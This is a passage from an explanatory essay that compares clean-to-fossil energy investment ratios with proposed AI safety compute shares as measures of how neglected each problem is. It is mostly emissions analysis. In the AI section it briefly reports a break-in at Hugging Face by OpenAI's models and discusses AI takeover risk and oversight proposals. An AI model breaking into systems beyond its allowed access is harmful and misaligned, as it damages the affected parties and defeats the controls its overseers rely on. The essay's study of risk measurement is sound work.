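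The main reply is that results show how much of a problem is left, not what the next dollar would achieve. One commenter noted that a severe problem nobody can solve would always count as neglected on this test, so donors would fund it forever and achieve nothing. Another drew almost the opposite conclusion, that if many people have worked on climate change and emissions still haven't flattened, the easy opportunities have probably gone. That goes too far, because the money may have gone to the wrong projects and left good ones untouched, and finding out requires looking at the projects. Good results can mislead too, because a campaign that has reduced a disease to its last ten cases may achieve more with its next dollar than with any before it.

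### Emissions since 2015

By the 2020 writer's test, climate change may soon stop being neglected. *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), which summarizes the yearly carbon account of the Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, projects that fossil fuels and cement will emit 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this year, 0.4% less than in 2025. But the projected total, including deforestation and other changes in land use, is 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion.

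From 2015 to 2025, the clean-to-fossil investment ratio more than doubled, from 0.8 to about 1.8. Total emissions kept growing over that decade, but much more slowly. They grew by an average of 0.3% a year, or about 3% in total, compared with 1.7% a year, or about 18%, in the decade before.

Clean energy can't account for all of the slowdown. According to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), land-use emissions averaged 4.9 billion tonnes a year over 2016–25, around 21% less than in the previous decade, and solar farms and electric cars do little to protect forests. Because land-use emissions were falling, fossil emissions must have grown faster than the total.

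It is also too early to say that fossil emissions have peaked. The projection for 2026 ranges from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%. *Projection of global daily CO2 emissions in 2026* (2026) gives a separate estimate of only a 0.1% fall. Evans (2026), a climate journalist, reports that, according to the IEA's latest *World Energy Outlook*, emissions "might have peaked in 2025". Oil accounts for much of this year's fall. Oil emissions dropped 1.9% after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, while coal emissions rose 0.6%. Glen Peters, a Global Carbon Project researcher, says that a one-year drop is not a peak unless structural change drives it.

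Emissions are a less exact measure than they first appear. This year the Global Carbon Project raised its estimates for past years by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, largely because new research suggests that cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide than scientists had thought. That revision is twice the size of the fall projected for 2026. It hardly affects the ten-year trend, but it is a reason not to read much into a single year's change.

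Flat emissions are also a weak definition of success, because warming depends on how much carbon dioxide has built up in the air. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, says the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, or 1,035 billion for 2°C. If emissions stayed at this year's rate, the world could pass the 2020 test and still use up the first budget in less than four years and the second in 24.

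However, emissions can stay flat even when much of the work to cut them succeeds. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*, estimate that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of emissions in 2025. Without it, and with everything else unchanged, fossil emissions would have been more than a quarter higher. Judging what spending achieved means comparing emissions with what they would have been without it, and nobody can measure that second figure directly.

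Comparing regions in a single year gives no closer match between the ratio and emissions.

| Region | Clean-to-fossil investment ratio, 2026 | Projected change in fossil emissions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | roughly 17 to 1 | −1.5% |
| Japan (ratio includes Korea) | roughly 9 to 1 | −1.0% |
| China | 2.5 to 1 | −0.9% |
| India | 1.8 to 1 | +4.4% |
| United States | 1.6 to 1 | −1.3% |

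India and the United States have similar ratios, but emissions are rising in India and falling in the United States. Europe's ratio is about ten times the American one, yet emissions are falling at nearly the same rate in both places. These comparisons cover only one year, so they are weak evidence, especially as American coal emissions were unusually high in 2025. Progress is clearer over a longer period. Between 2016 and 2025, 40 economies that produce 26% of the world's fossil emissions cut those emissions significantly while growing, up from 22 economies in the previous decade.

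### Old plants, rising demand and cheaper panels

Investment pays for new equipment, whereas emissions come from everything still running. Suppose a country has 100 coal plants of equal size. Each year 2.5 of them close from old age and demand for power grows by 2%, so the country needs 4.5 new plants. If it builds 3 clean plants and 1.5 coal plants, a ratio of 2 to 1, the number of coal plants falls only from 100 to 99. If demand grows by 5% instead, it needs 7.5 new plants. At the same ratio, 2.5 of those burn coal, so the number of coal plants stays at 100.

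In symbols, let d be the share of plants that close each year, g the growth in demand, and r the ratio of clean to coal plants among new ones. Starting from an all-coal system, the number of coal plants falls only if

r > g / d

The ratio needed is 0.8 to 1 in the first case and more than 2 to 1 in the second. This helps explain why India and the United States can have similar ratios but opposite results. India's electricity demand is growing by 6.4% a year, and the Energy Transitions Commission finds that this growth is absorbing new clean capacity before it can displace coal.

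A country with 100 coal plants that built no more would still lose only 2.5 a year unless the owners closed some early. Closing a plant early or running it less can cut emissions a lot, but it adds nothing to clean energy investment and so barely affects the ratio. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) says that in many regions most new infrastructure is already clean, and the harder task now is to phase out old assets, especially coal plants in Asia.

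Demand is also rising outside the power sector. Renewables supplied 99% of the growth in electricity generation in 2025, but electricity is only about a fifth of the energy that people and companies use, and clean electricity covered just 40% of the growth in total energy demand. In the United States, data centres account for half of all new clean energy contracts and for the largest increase in new fossil-fuelled capacity. Some of the four technology companies' $730 billion therefore also makes climate change harder to solve.

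According to the Global Carbon Project's figures, solar power, wind power and electric vehicles will avoid roughly 0.5 billion tonnes more emissions in 2026 than in 2025, offsetting about two-thirds of the increase that rising demand would otherwise cause. That would leave an increase of about 0.25 billion tonnes. Since fossil emissions are projected to fall by about 0.15 billion, other causes, including the oil shock, must account for a reduction of around 0.4 billion.

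Falling prices make the investment ratio even less useful. The IEA found that a dollar spent on wind and solar in 2023 yielded 2.5 times as much energy as a dollar spent ten years earlier. The ratio can therefore fall while a country makes progress. If the price of solar panels halves and a country installs 50% more of them, its spending on panels drops by a quarter.

Some clean equipment is not yet doing much to cut emissions, though. Grid operators in China discarded nearly 10% of wind and solar output in the first half of 2026 because the grid couldn't carry it. In the United States, projects totaling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the grid. More spending on solar farms would raise the ratio in both countries, but spending on power lines might cut emissions more.

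### What would count as a result in AI

AI safety has no outcome measure comparable to tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted. Its funders most fear a one-time catastrophe, and the fact that it hasn't happened could mean that safety research works, that today's models are too weak to cause it, or that people have been lucky. The AI Futures Project argues that judging results afterwards doesn't work "when a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable". Climate campaigners can change course after seeing each year's emissions figures, but the equivalent evidence in AI safety would be the catastrophe itself, when it would be too late to act.

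Smaller incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, provide some evidence, but their number depends on how much people use AI and how hard they look for problems. If agents did ten times as much work next year and caused twice as many break-ins, the rate per task would fall by 80% while the harm doubled. A company that improved its monitoring could also appear to become more dangerous because it caught more incidents.

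The AI Futures Project's preferred measure is an estimate of future risk. Several independent assessors would get the same access as a company's employees and estimate the chance that its work over a stated period causes a catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and require the company to stay below a limit. In the group's example, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which regulation could lower to around 40%. With three leading companies, this means a limit of roughly 1% a month for each, since three companies running that risk for 18 months would together run a risk of 42%. The group admits that this is an enormous risk to allow, and contrasts it with the American aviation rule of at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

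Such an estimate would measure what donors care about more closely than any count of spending, but it would be far less reliable than emissions data. Two estimates of this year's change in global emissions differ by 0.3 percentage points, while in the surveys that Lee cites, AI experts' median estimate of catastrophic AI risk is six times that of forecasters. If the official estimate fell from 12% to 6%, AI might have become safer, or the government might have appointed more optimistic assessors. The AI Futures Project also expects companies to pressure the assessors, and worries that a limit on near-term risk wouldn't reward research that takes years to produce results.

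For now, then, results can't replace spending as a measure of neglect in AI, though they can help donors judge single projects.

### The ratios that energy scenarios require

Climate researchers can calculate how high the clean-to-fossil ratio needs to be. They start from a limit on warming, work out how quickly emissions must fall to stay within it, and design an energy system that would meet demand as emissions fall. They then get the ratio by comparing the cost of building the system's clean and fossil parts.

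The highest target comes from the IEA's net zero scenario, in which the energy sector stops adding carbon dioxide to the air by 2050. At a 2022 briefing reported in Cipher News' *Clean energy investments on the rise*, the IEA's chief economist, Tim Gould, said the ratio was 1.5 to 1 and would have to reach about 9 to 1 by 2030, with $4 trillion a year going to clean energy. A breakdown on the site GAPP Oil divides the nine dollars of clean investment per fossil fuel dollar into five for clean energy supply and four for efficiency and equipment that uses energy. For supply alone, the target is 5 to 1, compared with about 1.2 to 1 today.

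The ratio would have to rise by about 50% a year to get from 1.8:1 in 2026 to 9:1 in 2030. It has risen by less than 8% a year since 2015.

More clean investment alone would not be enough to reach a ratio of 9 to 1. The IEA's 2023 roadmap raised the clean energy requirement to $4.5 trillion a year, according to Jaynes (2023). If fossil fuel investment stayed at $1.2 trillion, the ratio would be 3.8 to 1. At 9 to 1, $4 trillion of clean investment means less than $450 billion for fossil fuels, a cut of more than 60% from $1.2 trillion. In the roadmap, demand for fossil fuels falls by 25% by 2030. Investment can fall much further than demand because companies need few new oil and gas fields when demand shrinks alongside the natural decline in output from existing ones.

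If companies cut fossil fuel investment before people have alternatives, the clean-to-fossil ratio rises but fuel runs short. The shortage from the Hormuz closure did cut emissions on a small scale, but this is an expensive way to cut them, and they may rise again when the oil returns.

BloombergNEF's *EIRP Climate Scenarios and Energy Investment Ratios* gives an average ratio of about 4 to 1 for 2021 to 2030. It covers only energy supply and draws on seven scenarios: one from the IEA, four that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assessed as consistent with 1.5°C, and two from a network of central banks. The actual ratio was around 1 to 1 in the first half of the decade, so the yearly ratios would have to average about 7 from 2026 to 2030 to bring the decade's average to 4. Total investment in energy supply by 2050 also varies widely among the scenarios, from $40 trillion to $114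 trillion.

Meeting the pledges that governments made in late 2023 is a more modest goal and would take a lower ratio. McCarthy's *The world is investing more in clean energy than fossil fuels* reports the IEA's view that investment in renewables would have to double, and investment in efficiency and electrification would have to almost triple. Applying these increases to the 2026 figures would bring clean energy investment to a little over $4 trillion, a ratio of about 3.5 to 1 if fossil fuel investment didn't change. How high is enough therefore depends mostly on the goal, since reaching net zero would take a ratio more than twice as high as keeping the 2023 pledges.

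### The shares proposed for AI safety

Nobody can derive a target for AI in the same way, because nobody knows how much risk a given amount of safety research removes. People who propose a share have had to base it on something else.

Bengio and colleagues chose a third of AI research budgets as the share for safety because they wanted safety funding to be comparable to capabilities funding. They didn't estimate what the money would achieve. A third for safety leaves two-thirds for everything else, a ratio of 1 to 2.

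ptd proposes 25% of compute and takes the number from nuclear power, where safety makes up at least 20–30% of a plant's capital cost. Companies would have to reach 25% by the time their models score 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The writer compares the Chernobyl disaster, which caused about $700 billion of damage, with what was arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that cost $3–6 billion. The strongest public model at the time scored 169. If danger doubles with every five points, as ptd assumes, a model scoring 205 would be about 150 times as dangerous, and a comparable attack could cost $440–880 billion, which is on the scale of Chernobyl.

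The analogy is weak because engineers know how to make a reactor safer, and the 20–30% is roughly what the known methods cost. In AI, much of the money would go to finding methods, which could take far more or far less than 25%. The nuclear figure is also a share of the cost of building the plant. The closest equivalent in AI would be a quarter of the $730 billion that the four companies are spending on buildings and equipment, or about $180 billion a year. The writer calls 25% "obviously, not enough", and defends it mainly as a commitment that companies might accept and that would set a precedent for stricter ones.

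The AI Futures Project bases its proposals on how much delay they would cause. Its August plan would leave 5% of a company's compute for capabilities research. The November plan, by Larsen and Dean, would allow about 15%, although their example stops at 19%. They chose the 15% cap because it would cause a year's delay. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

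In 2025, the economist Charles Jones used what people will pay to reduce their risk of death to estimate that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing existential risk from AI could be justified.

| Proposal | Ratio it implies | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues: a third of research budgets | 1 to 2 | Safety should have a priority comparable to capabilities |
| ptd: 25% of compute | 1 to 3 (against all other compute) | Cost of safety in nuclear plants |
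| Larsen and Dean: capabilities research cut to 19% of compute | 1 to 1.7 | Delay of about a year with a 15% cap |
| AI Futures Project: 25% for safety, 5% for capabilities | 5 to 1 | Modelled slowdown once AI can automate coding |

Anthropic's ratio for research compute was 1 to 16 in July, so it would have to rise eightfold to match what Bengio and colleagues asked for. Clean energy's ratio would have to rise fivefold to reach the IEA's 9 to 1. By these targets, the two problems look about equally far from success, although AI safety's economy-wide ratio is about 1,300 times lower than clean energy's. The similarity depends entirely on the choice of target, since Anthropic's ratio would have to rise eightyfold to match the AI Futures Project's August plan.

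A company can also meet a target ratio without doing any more safety work. Suppose it gives 64% of its compute to capabilities research and 4% to safety research. If it cuts capabilities research to 15% and gives all the freed compute to customers, its safety-to-capabilities ratio improves from 1:16 to about 1:4. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers receive about 70% of the freed compute. The delay in capabilities research may still be worthwhile, but the improvement in the ratio would be a poor measure of how much safety research had been done.

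The AI Futures Project also criticizes fixed shares because most of the extra time they provide comes early, while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when the risk is greater and more capable models could help with safety research. It therefore suggests that governments adjust the minimum shares as they measure new capabilities, and it considers a limit on risk better than any fixed share.

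Companies may still have reason to choose a safety share before anyone knows the right one. In Gan's model, a company loses little by committing to a constant share before it learns how productive safety research will be, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. The bigger danger is probably that the company won't keep the commitment, as happened with OpenAI's 20% pledge. Larsen and Dean propose audited reports, which could appear every two weeks and describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. Outsiders could then check both the size of the safety share and what it was used for.
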